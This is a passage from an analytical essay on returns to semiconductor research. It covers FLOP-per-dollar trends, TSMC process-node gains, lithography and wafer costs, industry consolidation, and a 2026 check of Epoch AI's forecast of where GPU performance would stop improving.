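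If cumulative semiconductor research kept growing at 5.4 percent a year, r for these three years was 40 divided by 5.4, or about 7.4. Davidson had expected the growth of cumulative research to slow toward 5 percent and below unless investors recognized the economic potential of AI. With r at 5.2 and research growing at 5 percent, FLOP/$ would have risen by 26 percent a year, which is slower than chips improved on Epoch AI's measure.

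The research input to this estimate is assumed, but r is not very sensitive to it. Annual spending of $80 billion is 5.4 percent of the cumulative total if that total is about $1.5 trillion. Over three years, NVIDIA spent about $24 billion more than it would have at $5.3 billion a year. Adding all of that to the total raises its growth by only half a percentage point a year and lowers r from 7.4 to 6.7. Even if the whole industry had doubled its annual research spending in 2023 and kept it there, r would be 4.3.

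Counting only NVIDIA's research gives a very different result. Its spending in 2022 and its earlier growth suggest it had spent very roughly $40 billion on research by early 2023. It spent another $40 billion over the next three years, so its cumulative research spending doubled, while performance per dollar doubled about 1.7 times.

| Assumption | Yearly growth of cumulative research | Yearly growth of performance per dollar | Implied r |
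|---|---|---|---|
| Research grows as in 2008–2018 | 5.4% | 40% | 7.4 |
| Same, low end of Epoch AI's range | 5.4% | 31% | 5.7 |
| Same, high end of Epoch AI's range | 5.4% | 51% | 9.4 |
| Industry doubles annual research in 2023 | 9.4% | 40% | 4.3 |
| Only NVIDIA's research counts | 23% | 40% | 1.7 |

The bottom row leaves out decades of research at other companies that partly account for the improvement in NVIDIA's chips, so it does not show that returns have collapsed. The choice of research category can greatly affect a forecast. For example, someone who used 1.7 as the r for the whole industry would expect very little from a general increase in chip research.

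Three years is also a short time for measuring FLOP/$. Epoch AI finds that price-performance grew by 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as NVIDIA's Blackwell generation took over most of the spending. With research growing at 5.4 percent a year throughout, those rates imply an r of about 1, then about 13. The estimate jumped because manufacturers release chips in generations and buyers switch to them over a few quarters, not because the difficulty of research changed that quickly.

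A longer comparison gives some support to the figure of 7.4. In 2025 dollars, NVIDIA's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did at launch in 2016 and delivers about 200 times the performance, or about 37 times the performance per dollar. Over nine years, that is again about 40 percent a year. But the comparison uses only two chips, a weakness it shares with Davidson's row for 2008 to 2018.

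### How much margins and number formats matter

NVIDIA's gross margin was 75 percent in the quarter to July 2026, so its revenue was four times its production costs. If competition cut that margin to 50 percent, prices would halve and FLOP/$ would double without any new research. Someone estimating r from prices alone would wrongly conclude that it had jumped.

Margins seem to have had little effect on the trend from 2023 to 2025, because they were already high at the start. NVIDIA's margin was about 73 percent in the financial year to January 2024. NVIDIA reports 75.5 percent for the next year and 71.3 percent for the year after, when a $4.5 billion charge on its H20 chips lowered the margin. Over the two years, revenue fell from about 3.7 to 3.5 times production costs, which would account for about 3 of the 40 percentage points. Excluding those lowers r from 7.4 to 6.8.

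Margins affect comparisons between sellers much more. Epoch AI values Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, but NVIDIA's at what customers pay NVIDIA. On that basis, Google's TPU v6e offers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as NVIDIA's GB300. If the GB300 were valued at a quarter of its price, which is roughly what it costs NVIDIA to produce, it would offer more performance per dollar than the TPU v6e. If AI developers bought more of their computing from companies that design chips for their own use, average FLOP/$ would rise, partly because the developers would avoid NVIDIA's margin.

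Changes in number format, meaning how many bits a chip uses for each number, can distort r even more. AI developers have moved to shorter formats, which let a chip do more operations per second. Epoch AI allows for this by multiplying the number of operations by the bits in each, so that an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one. If buyers had moved from 16 to 8 bits during the three years, counting operations without this adjustment would have added a doubling and raised r from 7.4 to nearly 12. The data behind Davidson's GPU estimate have the opposite problem, because a 32-bit series misses gains that matter to AI developers. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), which also draws on Epoch AI's work, uses 32-bit arithmetic for consistency but notes that newer GPUs are often faster in less precise formats.

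Growth at a fixed precision is slower. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, finds that the 16-bit speed of machine-learning chips has risen by 36 percent a year, or 31 percent continuously compounded. This is speed per chip, so it overstates the growth of FLOP/$ if chips have also become more expensive. Even if prices had stayed constant, it would imply an r of at most 5.7.

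A rough calculation over a longer period shows the same effect. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* compares the cost of a fixed amount of computation on Titan, a 2012 supercomputer, with its cost on rented H100s in 2026. The cost fell 114-fold, from about $12 billion to $105 million. That is 34 percent a year, which implies an r of 6.3 with research growing at 5.4 percent a year. But Titan's speed rating is for 64-bit arithmetic and the H100's is for 16-bit. Weighting operations by their bit length, as Epoch AI does, reduces the improvement to about 28-fold, or 24 percent a year, and r to 4.4.

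None of the estimates that use industry-wide research growth and cover more than a few years is clearly below the 4.3 for 2008 to 2018. This is evidence against a steady fall in r since 2008 caused by a nearby ceiling, but it is not decisive, because one-time gains from chip design could have kept r for FLOP/$ high while the returns to making better transistors were already falling. One such gain comes from designing chips for neural networks, with circuits that do little except matrix arithmetic.

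## What each new generation of chips costs to make

Manufacturing data make it possible to separate progress in transistors from progress in chip design. Transistor density now rises far more slowly than it did under Moore's Law, and transistors may no longer get cheaper from one generation to the next. Improvement in energy efficiency has slowed less.

The industry calls each generation of manufacturing technology a process node and sells it under a name such as 5 nm or 2 nm. These names no longer match any dimension of the transistor. Most of the world's advanced chips come from TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips that other companies design and sell. Its recent nodes are N7, N5, N3 and N2. It has also announced A16, A14, A13 and A12, whose numbers are in tenths of a nanometre.

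### The gains at each node

The gains below are TSMC's own claims. Most come from two Tom's Hardware articles, *TSMC Reveals 2nm Node* and *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026), and those for N2 come from a third, *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm-class chips*. The logic density of N3E, an improved version of N3, comes directly from TSMC.

| Step | Start of production | Speed at the same power | Power at the same speed | Chip density | Logic density |
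|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N7 to N5 | 2020 | +15% | −30% | – | – |
| N5 to N3E | 2023 | +18% | −34% | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| N3E to N2 | 2025 | +10–15% | −25–30% | 1.15 times | up to 1.2 times |
| N2P to A16 | 2027 | +8–10% | −15–20% | 1.07–1.10 times | – |
| N2 to A14 | 2028 | +10–15% | −25–30% | 1.2 times | 1.23 times |
| A14 to A13 | 2029 | – | – | – | 1.06 times |

A chip designer can take the extra speed or the power saving, but not both in full. N2P is a refined version of N2. TSMC plans to follow A16 with A12 in 2029 but has not published figures for A12.

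Chip density is lower than logic density because chips also contain SRAM (the fast memory on a processor) and analog circuits. AnandTech's *TSMC Unveils N2 Process Node* explains that TSMC calculates chip density for an imaginary chip with 50 percent logic, 30 percent SRAM and 20 percent analog circuits. The last two barely shrink any more, so improving the logic makes only part of the chip denser.

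N2 followed N3E by about two and a half years and increased transistor density by 15 percent. That is 5.6 percent a year, a rate at which density would take more than twelve years to double. Under Moore's Law, the transistor count grows 35 percent a year. That figure also includes growth in chip size, but no plausible correction for this would close the gap.

There is no good reason to suspect that TSMC is understating its progress, because a manufacturer looking for customers has a strong incentive to present its gains generously. SemiWiki, a trade publication, notes that the company's conference paper on N2 lacks the technical detail such papers usually give, which makes the claims harder to check.

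### Why finer patterns cost more

A manufacturer prints circuits by projecting a pattern of light onto a silicon wafer, a disc 300 mm across with a light-sensitive coating. This is lithography. ASML, which makes the most advanced lithography machines, gives the formula for the smallest feature that a machine can print:

CD = k1 · λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, not the exponent for duplicated research. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how much light the optics can collect and focus. The factor k1 depends on the rest of the manufacturing process and can't go below 0.25 for a single exposure.

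Older machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nm and have a numerical aperture (NA) of up to 1.35, so one exposure can print features no smaller than about 36 nm. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nm, which lowers the limit to about 10 nm at an NA of 0.33. The newest type, High-NA EUV, has an NA of 0.55 and a limit of about 6 nm.

EUV light is hard to produce. According to ASML's *Light and lasers*, an EUV machine flattens a falling droplet of molten tin with one laser pulse and vaporises it with another, 50,000 times a second. A higher numerical aperture also requires larger and more precise mirrors to guide the light.

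Double patterning lets a manufacturer print smaller features than a single exposure can by splitting the pattern between two exposures, each printing every other line. It needs a second mask (the template for the pattern), a second pass through the machine and more etching, and the two patterns have to line up almost perfectly. Intel chose EUV double patterning for its 18A node when High-NA production machines were not ready in time, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Ship First High-NA EUV Tool This Year*.

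The price of a lithography machine can be a misleading guide to the cost of making chips, because newer machines also work faster. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's High-NA chipmaking tool will cost $380 million* puts a standard EUV machine at about €170 million in 2024 and a High-NA machine at about €350 million. ASML's *Annual Report 2025* records sales of 44 standard and four High-NA machines in 2025. Quartr's *ASML (ASML) Q4 2025 earnings summary* puts total EUV system sales for the year at €11.6 billion. If the High-NA machines sold for €350 million each, the standard ones averaged about €230 million, or 36 percent more than the 2024 price.

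But most of those standard machines could process 220 wafers an hour, up from 160, as ASML's managers told investors (Equibles, *Earnings Call Transcript*). This 38 percent increase kept the machine cost of exposing one wafer almost unchanged.

High-NA machines are not yet as good value. *ASML ships first high-NA EUV production scanner* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that the first production model handles 175 wafers an hour. The machine costs €350 million, which makes its machine cost per exposure about 1.9 times that of the latest standard model. If one High-NA exposure replaces two standard ones, the lithography cost is about the same, and the manufacturer gains only by skipping the other steps of double patterning. The manufacturer also has to adapt its factory to a larger machine. According to TechPowerUp (2024), High-NA halves the area that one exposure can cover, which is awkward for the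 largest AI chips because they nearly fill the full area of a standard exposure.

TSMC does not plan to use High-NA EUV machines before 2030. They can print finer patterns than standard EUV machines, but the company does not yet consider them worth the price. Its deputy co-chief operating officer, Kevin Zhang, called them "very, very expensive" and said TSMC could still get gains from standard EUV.

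New transistor shapes also add steps. Through N3, TSMC built transistors with a fin-shaped channel and a gate, the part that switches the current, on three sides of it. In N2, the gate surrounds a stack of thin silicon sheets. This reduces leakage, the problem that helped end Dennard scaling, but the manufacturer has to grow alternating layers of two materials and then etch one of them away. A16 also moves the power wires to the back of the chip, which frees space on the front and delivers current more efficiently but requires processing both sides of the wafer. SemiAnalysis attributes the long time an N3 wafer spends in the factory to the growing number of steps.

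### Factories

Rock's law, named after the investor Arthur Rock, holds that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Costs have risen more slowly than that for much of the industry's history. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) finds that the cost of a leading-edge factory rose by 11 percent a year over twenty-five years, which means it doubled every six or seven years. The cost rose about 14-fold in that time, whereas doubling every four years would have raised it 76-fold.

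More recent estimates are closer to Rock's law. Thompson and Spanuth cite an industry figure of about $7 billion for a next-generation factory in 2017. The consultancy IBS later estimated $28 billion for a 2 nm factory that produces 50,000 wafers a month, about $8 billion more than for 3 nm, according to TechSpot's *TSMC could charge over $30,000 for each 2nm wafer*. TSMC started 2 nm production eight years after the $7 billion estimate, so the cost would have doubled twice in that time. However, the two figures may refer to factories of different sizes, and neither comparison is adjusted for inflation.

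Construction cost is more useful as a figure per wafer. A factory that makes 50,000 wafers a month makes three million in five years, a common period for writing off equipment. At $28 billion for a 2 nm factory, construction costs about $9,300 per wafer, compared with about $6,700 for a 3 nm factory with the same capacity. The capital cost per wafer therefore rises by 40 percent, but a 2 nm wafer holds 15 percent more transistors, so the capital cost per transistor rises by about 22 percent.

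The effect of a factory's price on r depends on the measure of performance, A. If A is transistor density or FLOP/J, the price has no effect. If A is FLOP/$, a more expensive factory matters to the extent that it raises the price of computation. A factory that costs 40 percent more and makes chips that do 60 percent more computation would lower the capital cost per unit of computation. Spending on the factory never belongs in cumulative research input, because the industry learns little from building another copy of a factory.

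### The cost of a transistor

A chip designer pays TSMC by the wafer. TSMC doesn't publish its prices, so the figures below come from trade reports that mostly rely on unnamed suppliers.

| Node | Reported price of a wafer | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 28 nm, in 2014 | about $3,000 | TechSpot |
| 5 nm | about half the 2 nm price | Tom's Hardware |
| 3 nm | $20,000, or $25,000–27,000 | TrendForce, TechNode |
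| 2 nm | about $30,000 | all four |
| 1.4 nm (A14) | up to $45,000 | TechNode |

The sources agree on the price of 2 nm wafers but not of 3 nm wafers. TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) describes a rumour that a 2 nm wafer would cost 50 percent more than the $20,000 charged for 3 nm, and a later report that the increase would be 10 to 20 percent. TechNode's *TSMC sets 2nm wafer price at $30,000* (2025) gives $25,000 to $27,000 for 3 nm. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm process will reportedly get another price hike* gives the price for 5 nm, and TechNode's *TSMC nears 2nm rollout with per-wafer prices climbing to $30,000* (2025) gives the forecast for 1.4 nm.

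The change in cost per transistor is the ratio of wafer prices divided by the ratio of transistor densities. If a 3 nm wafer costs $25,000, a 2 nm wafer costs 1.2 times as much. The 2 nm wafer holds 1.15 times as many transistors, so each transistor costs 1.2/1.15, or about 1.04, times as much.

| Price of a 3 nm wafer | Change in cost per transistor, mixed chip | Change in cost per transistor, logic only |
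|---|---|---|
| $27,000 | −3% | −7% |
| $25,000 | +4% | no change |
| $20,000 | +30% | +25% |

The cost per transistor stayed roughly flat or rose considerably from 3 nm to 2 nm, depending on which 3 nm wafer price is right. Wccftech (2025) suggests that the price gap between the two nodes looks small because TSMC is raising the price of 3 nm. If so, the lower 3 nm price better shows how the cost changed between the two launches. But TrendForce reports that prices of older nodes will rise only by single-digit percentages in 2026, which would leave a $20,000 wafer below $22,000. At least one of the reports is probably wrong, unless they describe different customers.

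Density gains used to outweigh increases in wafer prices by a wider margin. When a new node doubled density and the wafer price rose by 20 percent, each transistor became 40 percent cheaper.

Ten years ago, manufacturers already disagreed about whether the cost per transistor was still falling. Thompson and Spanuth report that Samsung thought it was rising, and that Qualcomm thought 28 nm might be the cheapest size. TSMC claimed that the cost was still falling at the historical rate. Intel and GlobalFoundries also thought it was falling, but acknowledged that they had to shrink transistors by more than usual at each node to keep it falling. With a density gain of 15 percent, that is largely no longer possible.

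A 2 nm transistor can also run faster than a 3 nm one or use less power. If a 2 nm chip runs 10 to 15 percent faster at the same power, its manufacturing cost per operation is 5 to 9 percent lower than a 3 nm chip's, assuming a 3 nm wafer price of $25,000. At a 3 nm wafer price of $20,000, it is 13 to 19 percent higher. The faster chip also uses 9 to 13 percent less electricity per operation. Running it at the old speed instead cuts electricity per operation by 25 to 30 percent.

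TSMC plans to start producing its A14 node in 2028, and the top of the rumoured range for its wafer price is $45,000. At that price, an A14 wafer would cost 50 percent more than an N2 wafer and have 1.2 times the density, so each transistor would cost 25 percent more. Even a 15 percent gain in speed would not make up for that increase.

These prices include TSMC's profit, so a wider margin could make the price per transistor rise even as the cost falls. Commercial Times, a Taiwanese newspaper cited by TrendForce (2024), attributes the price of 2 nm partly to TSMC's near-monopoly. Analysts try to separate cost from margin by estimating costs from the bottom up. TechInsights' *TSMC Leading Edge Wafer Pricing and Corporate Outlook* (2026), for example, combines a model of manufacturing costs with technical analysis and TSMC's company filings.

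A rough calculation from the IBS estimate suggests that construction adds about $2,700 more to the cost of a 2 nm wafer than to that of a 3 nm wafer. That would account for about half of a price increase from $25,000 to $30,000, or about a quarter of an increase from $20,000 to $30,000. Materials, labour, extra processing and profit must account for the rest.

### Research on the process and the design of a chip

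Estimating r requires the cost of research, which is the least certain figure for each node. TrendForce's 2024 article says research for 3 nm may have cost more than $4 billion. TechNode, also citing Commercial Times, says it cost $725 million to bring 2 nm from research to mass production. It seems unlikely that 2 nm cost less than a fifth as much to develop. TSMC spent $5.5 billion on research in 2022, and at that rate $725 million would last less than two months. Commercial Times may have given the cost of something narrower, perhaps the design of a single chip.

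Thompson and Spanuth estimate that developing a new generation of chips and getting it into production costs roughly as much as a factory, or about $7 billion around 2017. People outside a chipmaker can't easily make a better estimate, because engineers work on several nodes at once and much of the research takes place at equipment makers such as ASML. ASML's research spending rose 9.2 percent in 2025, to €4.7 billion.

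One can still roughly estimate r from the industry-wide growth of cumulative research, which is 5.4 percent a year in Davidson's data, instead of from the cost of each node. The calculation below for computation per joule assumes that a chip runs at the same speed as its predecessor and uses less power.

| Step | Assumed interval | r for chip density | r for logic density | r for computation per joule |
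|---|---|---|---|---|
| N5 to N3E | 3 years | 1.6 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| N3E to N2 | 2.5 years | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.1–2.6 |
| N2 to A14, as planned | 2.5 years | 1.4 | 1.5 | 2.1–2.6 |

These values are all well below the r of about 5 that Bloom and colleagues' data imply for the transistor count between 1971 and 2014. This is considerable evidence that returns on density have fallen, not just that each doubling takes more effort than the last. The assumed growth of research is unlikely to explain the difference, because r would be 5 for the step to N2 only if cumulative research had grown by just about 1 percent a year.

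However, the recent steps don't show r falling steadily toward zero. If TSMC delivers A14 on time with the promised gains, r for density will be slightly higher than at the previous step. The r for energy efficiency shows no clear decline across the three steps. Each value rests on one company's claims about one or two products, so small differences between rows mean little.

The result also depends on what counts as one chip. TSMC can connect several pieces of silicon in one package, and it plans to increase the largest package from 5.5 to 14 times the area of a full exposure by 2028 (TSMC, 2026). A package that size would hold about ten large computing chips along with stacks of memory. The number of transistors in the package would rise much faster than their density. But a larger package uses more silicon, so it doesn't make each transistor cheaper.

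Designing a chip is a separate research cost that falls on the designer rather than the manufacturer. Thompson and Spanuth put it at about $80 million for a specialised chip on a 16 or 14 nm process in 2018, and about $30 million on older technology. Masks made up the largest part, followed by labour, design software and licences for ready-made circuit blocks.

Consultancies often publish much higher estimates for newer nodes, up to hundreds of millions of dollars. They typically assume a large chip, estimate the engineers and time needed for each stage of its design, then add the cost of software, licences, masks and test chips. The total depends heavily on the size of the chip, how much of it is new and whether the estimate covers the software that customers will run. A company that already has a similar design pays far less. The difference between such an estimate and the $80 million is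 therefore not a reliable measure of the rise in design costs.

TSMC has adapted its nodes to these costs. A13 shrinks the dimensions of A14 by about 3 percent and keeps the same design rules, so customers can move an existing chip to it with little new work. N2U does the same for designs made for N2P. The gains are small, but customers don't have to pay for a new design to get them.

### Fewer manufacturers

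In 2002 and 2003, 25 companies could make chips at the leading edge. By the mid-2010s there were four: Intel, TSMC, Samsung and GlobalFoundries. GlobalFoundries dropped out in 2018.

Thompson and Spanuth attribute this fall in the number of companies to fixed costs, which companies have to pay however many chips they sell. Including process development, these costs rose by 13 percent a year, while semiconductor sales grew by 5 percent. The remaining companies coped by taking over the customers of those that left. If the market had been evenly divided, each remaining company's share would have risen from about 4 to 25 percent, or 14 percent a year. Together with the growth of the market, that was more than enough to keep up with costs, but such an increase can't happen again, because a company with a third of the market can at most triple its share.

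They calculated that if these trends continued, the leading edge would have room for only one manufacturer by some date between 2026 and 2032, depending on how fast the market grew. They expected companies to release new nodes more slowly instead, because the trend in costs could not continue.

Thompson and Spanuth argue that high costs and slow progress reinforce each other. For decades, better processors attracted more buyers, whose money paid for the next improvement. They think this cycle has reversed. Performance per dollar of general-purpose processors improved by 48 percent a year from 2000 to 2004, but by 8 percent a year from 2008 to 2013. Intel's chief executive said that people now replaced their computers every five or six years instead of every four. Fewer sales make the next factory harder to pay for, which slows progress further. Intel's spending on research and new factories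 rose from 60 percent of its production costs to more than 100 percent in ten years, and the company went from introducing a new node every two years to every three.

Slow progress also makes buyers switch to specialised chips. Thompson and Spanuth give an example in which a general-purpose processor costs $100, split equally between production and fixed costs, and lasts four years. A specialised chip also costs $50 to produce, but its buyers share $30 million in design costs. With 81,000 buyers, each chip costs about $420, enough to buy general-purpose processors for about 17 years of use. If the specialised chip is twice as fast and general-purpose processors improve by 8 percent a year, the two options do equal work over those 17 years. When processors improved by 48 percent a year, a specialised chip with the same advantage needed a million buyers to break even.

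They add that specialised chips often do well enough on older nodes, so every user who switches leaves less demand for new factories.

Parts of this account have held up well. ASML describes a chip manufacturing market with one dominant company, and general-purpose processors have lost ground to specialised ones. But many of Thompson and Spanuth's interviewees doubted that going below 7 nm would be worthwhile, and TSMC has since brought 5 nm, 3 nm and 2 nm chips into production. Intel's financial accounts were also a poor guide to the whole industry, because Intel mostly made its own designs, whereas TSMC could spread the cost of a factory over many companies' products.

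### How AI demand changed the calculation

AI companies have become some of the most important customers for the newest nodes, although Thompson and Spanuth expected buyers of specialised chips to move away from them. According to TrendForce's *TSMC's 2nm Node Reportedly Set for 60K Monthly Output in 2026* (2025), AI demand helped bring in more finished designs for 2 nm in its first two years than for 3 nm or 5 nm in theirs. TrendForce also reports plans for four factories that would together make 60,000 wafers a month. At $30,000 each, those wafers would bring in $21.6 billion a year.

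AI companies can pay these prices because silicon makes up little of what they spend on a chip. A wafer holds about 65 chips of 800 square millimetres, close to the largest size that one exposure can print. At $30,000 a wafer, the silicon costs about $460 per chip, or about $920 per working chip if half are defective. Even if the price of a wafer doubled, the silicon in each working chip would cost less than $2,000, and the finished products sell for tens of thousands of dollars. A phone maker would find such an increase much harder to afford.

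TSMC now plans its nodes around this difference. According to Tom's Hardware, its roadmap offers phone makers a cheaper, modest improvement every year. AI customers, for whom cost matters less, will get a larger one every two years, with A16 and then A12.

This is a strong argument against the claim that the industry can't afford further progress, at least while AI spending stays high. It doesn't show that returns to research have recovered, because more money for research and factories doesn't mean that each doubling of research yields more improvement.

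The larger factories also leave manufacturers more exposed if demand falls. At full capacity, a $28 billion factory that sells 50,000 wafers a month at $30,000 each takes in $18 billion a year. Construction costs spread over five years take up 31 percent of that revenue, and would take up 62 percent if the factory ran at half capacity and the price stayed the same. The manufacturer also has to pay for materials, staff and research on the next node.

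## Transistor size: a forecast of where GPUs would stop, and what followed

TSMC's newest nodes each raise transistor density by 20 percent or less, which suggests that transistors are getting hard to shrink but doesn't show where the shrinking will end. Epoch AI's 2022 forecast, *Predicting GPU Performance*, estimates that end point from the size of atoms. It predicts that the present kind of GPU will stop improving between 2027 and 2035, at 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP per second. The fastest chip of 2026 is already well inside that range of speeds, and chips are still improving. But much of the recent improvement came from sources other than smaller transistors, and some of those can't last long either.

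### Why transistors can't shrink forever

A transistor has a channel that carries current between two contacts, the source and the drain. A voltage on the gate opens or closes the channel, and a thin insulating layer, the gate dielectric, keeps current from leaking into the gate.

Electrons can pass through a barrier that they don't have the energy to climb over, a quantum effect called tunnelling. The resulting leak grows roughly exponentially as the barrier gets thinner, so removing a single layer of atoms can increase it greatly. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) reports that the gate dielectric was already only several atoms thick and tended to leak current. When the gate is shorter than about 10 nm, more electrons also tunnel through the channel, straight from source to drain, so the transistor leaks even when it is off. According to *A Compact Model of Silicon-Based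 Nanowire Field Effect Transistor for Circuit Simulation* (2014), researchers still disagreed about whether this leak or the gate's loss of control over the channel would be the first to stop transistors from shrinking.

Very small transistors also differ from one another. Manufacturers traditionally set a transistor's switching voltage by adding foreign atoms, or dopants, to the silicon. A cube of silicon 10 nm on each side contains about 50,000 atoms. If one in 5,000 is a dopant, the average cube has ten, but chance makes the number vary by about three from cube to cube. Leaving the channel undoped avoids this variation, but the switching voltage also depends on the channel's length. *Shrinking limits of silicon MOSFET's*, a numerical study of transistors around 10 nm long, finds the voltage rather sensitive to differences of a nanometre. Such variation is a serious problem for a chip with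 300 billion transistors, nearly all of which have to work.

Heat limits how many transistors a chip can use at once. Since the end of Dennard scaling, packing transistors more tightly has produced more heat per square millimetre, and Intel cancelled a 4 GHz processor for this reason in 2004. Markov cites extrapolations in which designers would soon have to leave 99 percent of a chip switched off at any moment. AI chips deal with the heat partly by spreading work over many slower cores and partly with liquid cooling. The MI455X, which AMD launched in July 2026, uses both and has a peak clock speed of 2.4 GHz.

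Thinner wires also cause trouble because they have more resistance. In the fast chips Markov describes, 50 to 80 percent of the logic gates only boosted signals along wires.

None of these obstacles sets an exact minimum size, and engineers have worked around several of them. A fin-shaped channel, for example, gives the gate better control, so the dielectric doesn't have to be as thin.

### How Epoch AI arrived at 0.7 nm

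The published estimates Epoch AI collected concern different parts of the transistor. Silicon's crystal lattice suggests an absolute minimum of about 0.5 nm for the gate. An estimate from 2010 put the shortest workable gate at 3 nm, and one from 2000 put the thinnest practical gate dielectric at 1.3 nm. The 0.7 nm figure comes from a 2020 prototype whose fin was a single layer of molybdenum disulfide, not silicon.

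Epoch AI treats 0.7 nm as a hard floor, not as the most likely stopping point. Its model samples the limit from a skewed distribution with a median of 1.5 nm and about 97 percent of its weight below 3 nm.

The model then applies this limit to process size, the number in a node's name, because the data list process size, not transistor dimensions. Epoch AI acknowledges that process size "seems to be a made-up term", but finds that it had closely followed the smallest dimension of real transistors.

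This is probably the weakest step in the forecast. The number in each node's name is roughly 0.7 times the previous one, because reducing every length by that factor used to double density. Manufacturers kept the naming pattern after density stopped following it. Going from 3 nm to 1.4 nm would raise density 4.6-fold if the names were real lengths, but TSMC's figures for N3E, N2 and A14 imply a rise of about 1.4-fold.

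Transistors are also much further apart than process names such as "3 nm" suggest. Rubin, NVIDIA's AI chip for 2026, has 336 billion transistors on two dies (pieces of silicon) made with TSMC's 3 nm process, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. If each die measures 800 square millimetres, close to the most that one exposure can print, the average transistor occupies a square about 69 nm wide, including its share of wiring and empty space. The smallest possible fin is therefore a poor guide to how densely manufacturers could pack transistors.

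The A14 process is due in 2028, and its nominal 1.4 nm is just below the median limit in Epoch AI's distribution. Going by names alone, transistors would therefore reach the forecast limit on schedule or early. But this is weak evidence that they are about to stop shrinking, because later processes can be given smaller numbers whatever happens to the transistors' dimensions.

### A model in two parts

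The first part of the model relates a GPU's speed to its features. Epoch AI began with 21 candidates and kept two, the number of cores and the process size, because further features improved the fit too little to justify a more complicated model. For 1,948 GPUs from 2006 to 2021, the fitted equation is roughly:

P = 1.2 × 10^10 × N^0.92 × s^−0.40

P is peak speed in FLOP per second, N is the number of cores and s is the process size in nanometres. Doubling the cores raises speed by 89 percent, and halving the process size raises it by 32 percent. Cores alone explain about 94 percent of the variation in speed, and process size adds little more than one percentage point. Small transistors still matter because they make room for more cores.

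The second part extends each feature along its past trend until it meets a limit. The number of cores had doubled every 2.7 years, and the process size had halved every 4.8 years. Once the process size reaches its limit, designers can still add cores by building each one from fewer transistors. Past GPUs used between 600,000 and 40 million transistors per core, and Epoch AI assumes that designers can't go far below 600,000. Speed stops rising once designers reach both limits.

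Epoch AI ran the model 1,000 times with different limits and growth trends. For the fastest GPUs, the median date was about 2030 for the size limit and 2033 for the core limit. The final speed of 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP per second is for 32-bit arithmetic and excludes the specialised matrix units that do most AI calculations.

These dates are sensitive to the assumptions. Halving the assumed minimum transistor size postpones the first limit by 4.8 years. For a typical GPU instead of a top one, the same method forecasts that progress will end between 2032 and 2044, at 3 × 10^14 to 5 × 10^15 FLOP per second. Epoch AI recognises that a typical GPU shouldn't have a higher ceiling than the best one, and has more confidence in the result for top GPUs. The two results differ, so the forecast ceiling depends on the fitted trends as well as on physics.

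The model leaves out vertically stacked chips, accounts for heat only where the published size limits already do, and has no separate term for larger chips. Epoch AI argues that a chip ten times as large would be only about 3.2 times as fast, citing Pollack's rule, a rule of thumb that a processor's speed grows with the square root of its size. But its own equation implies that ten times as many cores would make a GPU 8.3 times as fast. Its other argument, that a larger GPU does little for FLOP/$ because it costs more, is better.

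Epoch AI's figure for final price-performance, 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP/$, looks like a mistake, because it is the total computation one such GPU would do in three years. Dividing by a price of $10,000 per GPU gives about 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP/$. In the online discussion of *Predicting GPU performance*, the forecasters say they wanted to predict speed per dollar but found prices hard to estimate.

### Checking the forecast in 2026

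The forecast ranges from 100 to 1,000 trillion FLOP per second, measured as 32-bit speed on a GPU's general-purpose cores. A fair check has to use the same measure. The figures below come from AMD and NVIDIA.

| GPU | Year | 32-bit speed, trillion FLOP per second |
|---|---|---|
| AMD MI250X | 2021 | 48 |
| AMD MI300X | 2023 | 163 |
| AMD MI355X | 2025 | 157 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 2026 | 130 |
| AMD MI455X | 2026 | 315 |

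The MI300X passed the bottom of the range a year after the forecast came out. The MI455X is now at about three times the bottom of the range and a third of the top. Progress has also been faster than Epoch AI expected. Starting from the MI250X's speed, its trend for top GPUs, a doubling every 2.69 years, would have reached about 170 trillion FLOP per second by 2026.

None of this refutes the forecast, because progress could still stop before chips reach the top of the range. If 32-bit speed doubled every 2.69 years from now on, it would reach 10^15 FLOP per second around the start of 2031. Growth beyond that speed would show that the ceiling was too low.

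The fitted equation has already become less accurate. The MI355X has 16,384 cores, according to Wccftech's *AMD Instinct MI350 MI355X launched*. It is made on a 3 nm process, and the equation predicts 56 trillion FLOP per second for a chip with these specifications. Its actual speed is 2.8 times as high. That is 9.6 billion operations per second for each core, or four per cycle at a clock speed of 2.4 GHz, instead of the usual two (one multiplication and one addition). Designers had improved the cores themselves, which the equation doesn't account for.

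Counting whole packages also favors recent chips, because Epoch AI had assumed that GPUs would stay roughly the same size. Rubin contains two dies, so each supplies only 65 trillion FLOP per second, which is still below the range.

Another problem is that designers no longer prioritize this kind of speed. The 32-bit speed of AMD's chips fell slightly between 2023 and 2025, while the chips became much faster at the arithmetic that AI uses. Rubin's matrix units reach 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second in TF32, a format that stores 32-bit numbers but multiplies them with less precision. That is twice the top of Epoch AI's range, but the forecast explicitly excluded matrix units.

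### More silicon and more power

The gains from matrix units are large enough to change estimates of past progress. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) studied 102 NVIDIA products from 2007 to 2025 and found that 16-bit speed rose by 62 percent a year, compared with 36 percent in Rahman's data on a wider range of machine-learning chips. Their analysis also differs from Rahman's in treating matrix units as successors to general-purpose cores instead of fitting a separate trend, because the two compete for the same space on a chip.

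AMD's last two GPU generations let us separate several sources of progress. The figures come from AMD and ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* (2026).

| Measure | MI355X, 2025 | MI455X, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 185 billion | 320 billion | 1.7 times |
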